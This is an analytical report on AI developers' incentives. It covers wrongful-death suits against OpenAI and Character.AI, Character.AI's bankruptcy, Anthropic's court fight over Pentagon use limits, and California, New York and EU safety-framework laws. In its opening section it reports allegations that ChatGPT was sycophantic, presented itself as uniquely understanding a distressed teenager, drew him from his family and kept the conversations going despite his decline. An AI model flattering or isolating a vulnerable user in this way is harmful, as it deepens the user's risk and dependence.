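Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* claims strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. The negligence claims could survive even if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

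The Raines object to the features that made ChatGPT appealing as a companion. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that it presented itself as uniquely able to understand Adam and drew him away from his family to deepen his engagement. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped the conversations. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

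They allege that OpenAI cut safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to beat Google to a release. GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Tech Policy Press reports that Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test the model for dangerous behaviour. The complaint also cites a later OpenAI safety report as evidence that the company tested mainly with single prompts. If so, its tests would have missed what happens in long conversations, when a distressed user is most at risk.

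Other families also allege haste. Fortune (2025) reported that seven suits filed in November 2025 allege OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning far too ready to agree with and flatter users. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes an employee saying the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

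None of these claims has gone to trial, and proving that OpenAI rushed would not be enough. The families must also show that longer testing would have revealed the danger, and that OpenAI could have fixed it in a way that would have prevented the deaths.

OpenAI told the court that any harm came wholly or partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to NBC News, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The company also says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

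OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine's use was unforeseeable looks weak. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI could expect some to be teenagers in distress. On the day the Raines sued, the company published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The outcome on causation is harder to predict, because a jury could believe the chatbot made things worse and still doubt that it caused his death.

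### Where the California cases stand

California courts can assign similar suits from different counties to one judge. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court joined twelve suits, including the Raines', in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused them. The Raines, who had sued first, had opposed joining the suits, since a shared schedule meant waiting for the other plaintiffs.

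The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the suits. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so age checks alone would not have addressed most of them. Four rely on California's law against assisting suicide. Their lawyers want the court to treat a breach of that criminal law as proof of carelessness, so they would not have to establish what a reasonable chatbot company would have done.

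The cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, with Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. In August he approved a leadership team for the families' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits there on 14 October and expected them to join the coordinated group. It also reports that eight state attorneys general brought their own cases against OpenAI the same day.

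One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes a family still waiting at the start of December to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. Courts appear not to have ruled on the merits of the families' claims or set a date for a first trial. A federal judge has let a suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut proceed alongside a related state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI therefore has to defend similar allegations in several courts at once.

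GPT-4o was more than two years old when Schulman chose the lead lawyers, and OpenAI had withdrawn it from ChatGPT that February. Any judgment will therefore concern a model that most users stopped using long before. Any effect of the litigation on how chatbots treat teenagers has come mainly from what companies did while the cases were pending.

### Lawsuits and product changes

The dates are close enough to suggest a connection, but lawsuits were only one of the pressures on the companies.

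| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces new limits for minors and links to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| August 2025 | Reuters publishes Meta's internal chatbot rules | Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers |
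| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI promises parental controls the same day and launches them 34 days later |
| September 2025 | A federal inquiry begins and the Senate holds a hearing | OpenAI announces a system for estimating users' ages |
| October–November 2025 | Regulators ask questions and California passes a chatbot law | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors |
| January 2026 | A New Mexico child-safety case against Meta nears trial | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters |

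Litigation best explains Character.AI's first changes, which the company announced the day Garcia sued. It also explains much of what OpenAI did next. The Raines had asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI released parental controls within five weeks and started estimating users' ages a few months later. Five weeks is little time to build such a feature, so the lawsuit may have sped up work that had already begun.

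Meta first came under pressure from the press. Reuters reported on rules it had obtained that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and senators demanded an investigation the next day. Meta announced restrictions two weeks later. It later decided to suspend AI characters for teenagers, shortly before the New Mexico trial. That case was about child safety across Meta's apps, so the timing is only weak evidence that it prompted the decision.

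Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, introduced with a new age-checking system, was the most drastic change. The company said it was responding at least partly to regulators' questions, Fortune (2025) reported. California's new law did not require it to go that far. But private lawsuits were largely what had drawn regulators' interest. CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* traces the states' investigations to Garcia's 2024 wrongful-death suit, and the Los Angeles Times says the suits also prompted California politicians to pass new bills. Garcia's suit thus had more influence through its effect on officials than it could have had through damages alone.

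The new limits also had gaps. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that Character.AI's ban applied only to users who admitted to being under 18. A company that relies on teenagers to report their own age can announce a strict limit and still keep most of them as users. Age estimates based on behaviour are harder to evade, but they misclassify some adults, who then have to prove their age or accept a restricted product.

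A safety improvement can also affect pending cases. In California, a family may not use a company's later improvement to prove negligence, but since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) it may use the improvement in a strict product-liability claim to show that a safer design was possible. OpenAI's parental controls could therefore help the Raines. The company introduced them despite that risk, presumably because another death without them would have been far worse for it.

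Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, announced its October suits with a bereaved parent's complaint that OpenAI is free to talk to children. A lawyer could also point out that Character.AI had banned children from such conversations. OpenAI could reply that Character.AI sold companionship, whereas teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, and that Character.AI was bankrupt within a year of the ban.

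### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Families had continued to sue after the January settlement. The law firm Gibbs Mura announced another case in August in *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* (2026).

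Legal costs were not the main reason Character.AI failed. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent about $7 million a month on computing and $2.5 million on staff, but its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. At those rates, it would have lost more than $4 million before legal costs even in its best month for sales. It actually lost $8–9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

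The suits probably made it harder to find someone to cover those losses. In August 2025 Character.AI was discussing raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Investors would have had to consider that some of their money might go to plaintiffs. Employees were also leaving because they doubted the company would survive. Koebler points out that other AI companies lose money too, but that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising more, and Google and Meta have advertising revenue. The ban on minors may have cost Character.AI some income, though only about a tenth of its American accounts had a declared age under 18.

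In early December, Character.AI announced the result of its bankruptcy auction. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, bid just over $32 million for the app and business. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney, which once ordered Character.AI to stop using Disney characters, will pay another $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology and has already hired most of its staff. A Delaware judge will consider both deals at a hearing that starts on 7 December.

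### Who is left to pay

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If the company kept losing money at its earlier rate, about half of that would be gone by the planned closing date of 31 December, though its costs should have fallen after most of its staff left for Disney. Lenders with a claim on particular assets and the bankruptcy lawyers are also paid before ordinary creditors. Families with unpaid claims will share what remains with suppliers and other creditors. A buyer in bankruptcy usually takes the business free of its old debts, so the families probably cannot recover the rest from Smirks and Pangs.

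Even some of the families who settled may not have been paid. When the bankruptcy court held its first hearing in October, Character.AI still had only preliminary settlements with five of them, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The families who settled are better placed than later plaintiffs because Google was part of the January agreement and can easily pay, though the share it agreed to pay is secret.

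Google may again be the best source of compensation for anyone suing now. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses suits against the bankrupt company but normally not against other defendants. Conway's ruling offers a basis for suing Google, but it is harder to use for recent injuries because Character.AI was running on other developers' models by 2025. Character.AI can no longer pay judgments, so some victims of the app may find that no one legally responsible for their injuries can compensate them.

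The users' conversations are among the assets for sale. The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of people under 18. Adults' chat histories will go with the app so that users can keep their characters. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that these histories include profile names and internet addresses. Some chats describe self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, according to the state attorneys general who oppose the sale. They say that once the sale closes, the contract does not oblige the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. More than half of the app's downloads come from developing economies, where users may have fewer ways to object.

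### Who gained from taking the risk

Character.AI took a risk that Google had declined, and by the time the lawsuits arrived, much of the reward had gone to people whom the company's bankruptcy would not hurt. Early investors did well when Google's money bought them out in August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit over a user's death. The founders returned to senior jobs at Google, although Garcia still sued them. The employees who took over the company were left with shares in a business whose app has now attracted $24.7 million in cash, about 2.5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

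Google's caution meant giving up the chance to launch first, then spending at least $2 billion to license technology from researchers it had employed in 2021. Google was also sued over an app it had not released. Caution about its own chatbot could not have prevented this, because the claims arose from its deal with Character.AI and its alleged help in building the technology. Google was rich enough to recover from a late start, but a smaller developer that had waited as long might not have been.

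OpenAI has gained the most from moving early. ChatGPT became the world's best-known chatbot while competitors were still deciding what was safe to release, and no court has yet ordered OpenAI to pay for a user's death. The California cases could change that, but unlike Character.AI, OpenAI has been able to raise enough money to fight them in court while it continues to compete.

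## Military contracts: Anthropic's refusal and its rivals' acceptance

A developer that holds back usually loses business to a less cautious rival. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use its Claude models for two purposes. Anthropic faced losing far more than the contract, because the department declared the company a risk to national security and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

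### What the department asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

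In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

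Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on weapons by saying he did not think Claude could operate them reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address.

Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In public, at least, the two sides were arguing about who should set the limits, not about any planned operation.

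Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy, although the second implied that the department could not do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

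### The designation and what it put at stake

A supply-chain-risk designation allows the department to exclude a company from sensitive purchases because its products might let someone spy on, sabotage or disrupt government systems. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Hegseth used two laws: Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from hostile actors, and Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

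Before the formal letters arrived, President Trump and Hegseth had each announced much wider bans on social media.

| Measure | What it barred | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
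| Section 3252 letter, 3 March | Anthropic products in the department's national-security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Section 4713 letter, 3 March | Anthropic products in the department's purchases, including through contractors | Lawful (Washington, September) |

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%. It estimated the loss to its total 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". The two-year agreement was worth at most $200 million, so the estimated loss was at least ten times as large.

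Much of that threat came from Hegseth's post. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. After the letters came, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that they did not affect the vast majority of customers. If he was right, the one designation that courts have upheld should cost Anthropic far less than billions.

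A customer that punishes abstention also changes the incentives of the other suppliers. In the earlier two-firm example, both firms abstained when the practice brought in 15 but carried an expected liability of 20. Suppose a customer now charges 10 to any firm that abstains. Using the practice is then worth 25, which is more than the liability, so both firms use it and end up with 30 each. If both had abstained and paid the charge, they would have kept 40 each. In reality, the department would have found it hard to punish every supplier at once, since it needed at least one of them. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic was credible because he had other vendors.

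### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under Section 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin heard the rest of the dispute in San Francisco, at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her 26 March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* suspended both posts and the Section 3252 designation but left the department free to change suppliers. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

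On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, in an order included in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

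Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The government justified the designation with a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written after Hegseth announced the outcome. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic cannot access or shut down a model once the department has it. The government later argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

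Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a risk, which requires an "adversary". The company lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

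On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers attempts to sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble. But Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use these restrictions to block work the department considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

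Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. Her reading better fits the law's list, which begins with sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. The majority's reading could apply to any frontier developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. A defence secretary could therefore use the same law against OpenAI or Google after a similar disagreement.

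On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the request by early December.

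Until it does, contractors that use Claude in work for the department risk breaching their contracts, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful use

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a company's terms of service should not add to those limits. Michael also objected that no commander would want to depend on calling a company for permission. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says a company may decline the government's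 business, but a vital supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael disputed the second claim, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. But Amodei had told the department before the government announced its bans that the company had no objection to that use. The two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce its usage policy by technical means. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

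Anthropic's objection to weapons uses is stronger than its objection to surveillance. Manufacturers often tell customers that a product is unfit for a particular use, and Anthropic knows more than the department about how Claude fails. Its objection to lawful surveillance is partly a view about what the law should forbid, and the government can fairly say that Congress should decide that. But that argument only justifies buying from another company, which Lin said the department was free to do, not telling thousands of other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

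### What the refusal earned

Refusing also brought Anthropic some goodwill. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps the day after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. The ranking reflects a burst of downloads, though, and is weak evidence of how many people kept using Claude or paid for it.

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in the California case, warning that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing catastrophic misuse. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in Washington. Such support could help Anthropic recruit, since the signers work for its competitors, but there is no sign that it led those competitors to give up military work.

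Businesses were more nervous. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and some investors had similar worries. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations said their members were losing contracts and having to rebuild products that contained Claude. These accounts come from Anthropic and its supporters in court, but the government did not dispute that contractors had begun looking for alternatives.

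Anthropic's valuation nevertheless rose. The government cited the rise as evidence that the measures had done little harm, and Lin answered that her injunction had prevented the harm. By late November Anthropic had gone public, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The valuation and the listing show that a leading developer could refuse the department and still raise money, at least while a court blocked the harshest penalties. They don't show that customers rewarded the refusal, because Anthropic was also releasing some of the most capable models available.

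Anthropic probably also benefited from having a product the government wanted. A weaker developer would have had less to offer after a quarrel with its largest potential customer. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that at the start of December the company made Mythos 5.2 available to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud.

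### Where the work went

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that a government lawyer gave 30 September as the target for finishing the withdrawal. Because Anthropic refused, the department lost time and the use of a model that Hegseth himself had praised, but the military still had advanced AI.

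No public evidence shows that the department has used any company's model for either of the two disputed purposes, mass surveillance of Americans and running fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal therefore can't be said to have stopped either practice or passed it to a rival, though it did leave the decision about whether to allow them to its rivals.

OpenAI says it has not allowed these uses either. In principles published on 8 July, the company said its contracts with the department permit "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance" and bar using it "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or to make high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes all three limits. As written, they cover everything Anthropic had asked for and more.

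Without the full contract language, it is impossible to be sure why the department would accept from OpenAI what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. The limits may be weaker in the contracts than in OpenAI's summary, for instance if they forbid only what the law already forbids. Amodei took that view in a memo to his staff, published by The Information, which called the deal's safety measures "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. The other possibility is that the department objected more to the public argument than to the limits, which would fit Lin's finding of retaliation and Michael's email about being close to a deal.

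Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published its terms with the department, though Hegseth's January policy required the "any lawful use" clause in their contracts as well. If they accepted the clause without exceptions, the department can give them any task that OpenAI turns down.

A statute could close that gap by binding the department, whichever supplier it used. It would also answer the government's main complaint, because Congress, rather than a company, would set the limits. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI but has not specified which uses it means.

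## Safety promises that became legally enforceable

OpenAI's published limits on military work are part of a wider practice of making safety promises in public. Since 2023, frontier developers have written safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish their own. No AI law then required a company to follow its framework. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of the practice into law, so breaking a safety promise can now cost a developer money.

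### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Lawmakers found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some did not report enough to protect the public. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

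A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it controls the risks of models it runs only internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model could contribute to one by, for example, helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight.

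SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California can therefore penalise a developer for violating its framework, but not for writing a weak one or weakening it before its next release.

The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

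Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer ran the tests it promised, so SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks and report violations. If an employee shows that reporting a violation contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but those reports stay out of the public record.

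Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a start-up with a frontier model but little revenue has some duties under the law but cannot be fined under that clause for ignoring them.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York modeled its law closely on SB 53, but its legislators had first passed a tougher version. That version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in 2025, set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless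 of what the developer had promised.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how the amendments replaced much of the act's text with California's. The amendments also removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

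Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares New York's law with California's. Both require identical frameworks, so developers can use one document for both states. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but it lacks California's protection for whistleblowers. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements without a new statute. That power could matter more than the fines, because the office could ask for details that a vague framework leaves out.

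The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk, and it imposes safety duties on the developer. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. The code's safety chapter calls for measurable risk tiers, which SB 53 does not, and the European Commission's AI Office can assess whether a signatory has kept to them.

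OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, but Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and criticised the copyright provisions in particular as overreach. Meta and xAI must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance in some other way for the parts of the code they did not sign.

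Meta may also have declined to sign because of the copyright chapter, which asks signatories to keep their web crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. At the time, Meta was defending its use of pirated books in court in California. It did not give this as a reason, but xAI's choice suggests that a developer could find the code's safety promises easier to accept than its copyright promises.

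### How large the penalties are

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fines under American laws are far lower for any company those laws cover.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $5 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.02% |
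| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of revenue or €15 million | Just over 3% | 3% |

California can recover at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. A company with revenue of $5 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in September 2025, takes in that much in under two hours. If following its safety framework delayed a launch by a week and cost it a tenth of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $9.6 million, almost ten times the maximum penalty. SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so a company that skipped a test on several models might owe several penalties, but even twenty maximum penalties would total only 0.4% of $5 billion in annual revenue.

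### Why a vague promise is safer for the company

If a developer promises eight weeks of outside testing before every major release, then cuts the testing to four weeks after a rival launches early, it has plainly broken its promise. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have to prove that four weeks was inappropriate. The public learns more from an exact promise, but a plaintiff can also measure the company against it.

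Other areas of law also give developers reason to keep their safety promises few and vague. American courts usually reject claims based on vague, optimistic statements, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable person would rely on them. Shareholders can sue a listed developer over misleading statements. Warnings carry less risk, because an investor who loses money after reading one will find it hard to claim that the company hid the danger. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

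Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that keeping more detailed records would help careful developers defend themselves, because voluntary standards already carry legal force through negligence law. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance could reduce an operator's liability.

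The argument works well for records of what a company has done but less well for promises about what it will do, since a developer cannot know how much pressure a rival's next release will put on it. Nuclear operators follow safety rules that a regulator sets, whereas an AI developer that writes a stricter rule for itself takes on legal exposure that a competitor with vaguer rules avoids.

### Clauses about competitors

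The leading developers loosened their frameworks, most visibly by adding clauses that let them relax safeguards when a rival goes ahead without any. These laws may have contributed by making developers more cautious about what they promised, but most of the changes came before SB 53.

| Version | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | May lower safeguards if a rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53 |
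| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its own adoption may depend on what other developers adopt | Almost eight months before |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Five months before |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Replaces its commitment to pause | Almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect |

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly enough to threaten an imminent global catastrophe. The October 2024 version of the exception covered any other developer that was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add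 little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's 2023 framework barred it from deploying any model that it still rated above medium risk after safeguards. The April 2025 version added an option to adjust safeguards in response to a less careful rival. OpenAI may do this only if it confirms what the rival has done, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change. To avoid a race to the bottom, it also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

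The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework says that adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The first version, from May 2024, did not include this condition. Google explained that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer applies them.

All three companies have a reasonable point. If anyone can already download a model that gives expert help with cyberattacks, one company's refusal to provide it protects few people and loses the company customers. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has weakened its safeguards enough to justify weakening its own, and one careless developer can free all the others from their commitments. If one developer cut its safeguards from a level of 100 to 40, OpenAI's clause could allow it to go down to 41, and a third company might then use OpenAI's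 cut to justify another.

The clauses also differ in how far a court could enforce them. OpenAI would break its framework if it relaxed a safeguard without announcing it. Google's promise "may depend" on others, so it is hard to see how Google could break it. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework as written, including its exceptions, so a company that properly used one of these clauses would be complying with the law.

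The dates make SB 53 an unlikely cause of the competitor clauses, though developers could see regulation coming. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California's legislature had passed an earlier bill that would have made developers follow their own safety protocols. But Newsom vetoed that bill two weeks before Anthropic introduced its October 2024 clause, so fear of the bill should have had less influence on the wording. Competition is a simpler explanation, since both the clauses and the companies' stated reasons for them concern competitors.

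### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy's central commitment to pause. It now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and regular reports on its models' risks.

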